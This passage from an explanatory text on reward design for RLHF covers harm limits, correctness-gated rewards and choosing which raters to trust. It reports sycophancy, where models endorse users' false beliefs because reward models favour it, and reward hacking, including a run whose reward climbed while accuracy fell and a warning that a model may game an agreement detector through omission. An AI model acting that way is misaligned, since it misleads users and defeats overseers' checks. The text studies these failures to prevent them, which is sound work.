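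Safe RLHF enforces the limit with a penalty weight that the computer keeps adjusting during training. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found this unstable and used a fixed weight instead:

average helpfulness − λ × max(average harm − limit, 0)

This formula has the same shape as Choe and colleagues', because the penalty disappears once harm is below the limit. λ needs to be large enough that gains in helpfulness can't offset going far over the limit. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and λ is 100, exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 subtracts more than 10 points, which no gain in helpfulness could offset. So the best model under this formula exceeds the limit by at most 0.1, provided that some model can meet the limit. People preferred the resulting model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

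Pandit and colleagues also argue that comparisons are a poor way to set a limit, because comparisons of harm, like preferences, have no natural zero. If a rater has to say which of two harmless answers is worse, a model trained on that choice may score one of them as harmful. Five answers can produce ten comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one example, Safe RLHF's harm model gave a score of 0.80, or "unsafe", to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. The new model, trained only on labels, gave it 0.05. Experts who set a limit should therefore judge whether each answer is acceptable, not just which is better.

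A limit on average harm still permits some very harmful answers. If 96 answers score 0 for harm and four score 1, the average is 0.04, which is within a limit of 0.05. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Chittepu and colleagues that requires high confidence that the model is safe, not just a good average. If a single bad answer could cause serious injury, a company would also need to check each answer.

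Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, propose a floor that closely resembles unassisted walking. They require that training leave a model no more likely to endorse a user's false belief than it was beforehand. To achieve this, they subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses one:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

Here A is 1 if the reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the simplest case, all endorsing replies earn one score and all corrections earn another. λ should then equal how much higher endorsing replies score than corrections, or zero if they score lower. Suppose the starting model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, endorsement scores 0.4 points higher, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, as in earlier examples. With λ at 0, training would raise endorsement to 96%, while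 setting λ to 0.4 would keep it at 30%.

That result also shows the weakness of using the starting point as a floor, since 30% may be far too high. To apply the penalty, an engineer needs to know which beliefs are false, and can't establish that from either the user's rating or a stranger's impression.

Shapira and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change to training that meets their requirement, but they didn't train a model with it. To test for the problem it addresses, they took many questions containing a mistaken belief, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored the replies with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased endorsement on those questions and reduced it on the others. The researchers also conjecture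 that models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic, because those people hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

### Rewarding style only when the answer is right

An engineer can also make one reward depend on another. Suppose a reply can earn one point for being correct and one for pleasing the user. If the engineer adds the points, a pleasant wrong answer ties with a blunt correct one. If the engineer counts the user's point only when the answer is correct, the pleasant wrong answer gets 0, the blunt correct one gets 1, and a pleasant correct one gets 2.

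Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of gate at Nvidia in *GDPO*, with brevity as the second aim instead of users' approval. They rewarded a model for solving mathematics problems and for keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens, or word pieces. Brevity was much easier to learn, so the model optimized mainly for that. Cutting the weight on brevity by a quarter or a half made little difference. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

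| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards added together | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Brevity rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Adding the rewards together made the model slightly less accurate than it was at the start, while the gate made it more accurate. The gate also made its answers somewhat less brief, as one would expect from putting accuracy ahead of brevity. If models also learn to please users more easily than they learn to be right, slightly reducing the weight on thumbs-up ratings may have just as little effect.

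The training method can also lose information from the rewards. A common method compares several answers to the same question and rescales their total rewards by the group's average and spread. Two answers with totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 also become −0.71 and 0.71, so the model gets no extra credit for meeting both aims instead of one. Liu, Dong and colleagues rescale each reward separately before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. Both trained versions in the table used their method.

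*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and likewise recommends a gate on correctness when a model starts to exploit a combined reward. But a gate can't help a model that almost never gets the answer right, because the model will hardly ever receive the second reward. A gate also needs a dependable check, which mathematics has but advice about a friendship lacks. For such advice, an engineer can gate only on narrower points, such as whether the reply invented a fact about the friend.

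### From disagreement to a training signal

The engineer of the prosthetic foot that adjusts its own stiffness should first write down the target, because comfort today, walking speed and a healthy back in ten years may each call for a different stiffness. If the target is just "a good foot", nobody can show that either the wearer or the prosthetist is wrong.

Each party should answer only questions about what they can perceive. The wearer can report whether the heel strike jars and whether they trust the foot. The prosthetist can report whether the foot slaps the ground, but shouldn't have to guess at comfort. For a chatbot, the user can say whether the reply addressed what they meant, an outside reader can say whether the chatbot assumed the worst about someone else, and someone with the tool log can say whether the booking went through. Raters also need a way to answer "I can't tell",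 which the engineer should record as a missing answer, not a middling score.

The company has to collect some ratings later, once people have seen what happened, from users it picks at random. It doesn't need many. If it asks 200 users a week later whether they regret following the advice and 100 reply, it will know the share who do to within about 10 percentage points, although people who ignore the question may differ from those who answer.

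Before averaging the two people's judgments, the engineer should find out why they disagree. Repeating the question separates noise from a real difference. If the wearer and the prosthetist each judge the foot ten times, their averages will typically be off by 1.8% and 7.3%, and the gap between them by about 7.5%. A gap of 5% could easily be chance, but one of 26% is 3.5 times the typical error. If the gap is just noise, the engineer can average the judgments. If one person lacks a fact, the engineer can supply it and ask again. If the two are judging different things, the engineer can optimize for one judgment while keeping the other above a set minimum.

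The most useful disagreements to read are those where the user was delighted but a check failed, because training on the user's rating would encourage more such cases.

Once training begins, the engineer has to test the signal again. OpenAI's launch test for GPT-4o used the same kind of rating that the company had just trained the model to earn. At least one check should therefore stay out of training. In Meta's experiment, the count of goodbyes was such a check, although the researchers had to read replies to learn what to count. The engineer also has to monitor a floor as closely as a rating. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an automatic detector of agreement may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out.

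### Whom to trust in common cases

| Situation | Whom or what to trust | Sign that the choice is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Pain, comfort or effort | The affected person, asked during use | Their answers change when the same setting returns |
| Taste in replies | The user, blended with the group until they have given enough ratings | Predictions for this user are no better than the group average |
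| Facts and hidden failures | An automatic check, or someone with the logs, sources and time | Approved answers fail a later spot check |
| Slow effects on the body | Measurements as a floor, with the person choosing above it | People stop using the device, or injuries appear despite good measurements |
| Whether the AI helped at all | A comparison with people or tasks randomly assigned to go without it | People drop out or hold back tasks to avoid going without |
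| Advice about a quarrel | The user on what they want, and an outsider on whether the reply distorts the facts | Users regret acting on it, or the other person reports harm |
| Choosing between two versions | Average ratings from many users, plus checks that neither version trained on | Ratings rise while the checks get worse |

Some cases fit more than one row. A stroke patient's setting affects both comfort today and recovery over months, so the patient should choose among the settings that pass the gait checks. If the patient understands that a gentler current will reduce forward push somewhat and still wants it, the clinic can lower the required minimum, because the patient bears the loss. A company shouldn't let a user lower a minimum that protects someone else.
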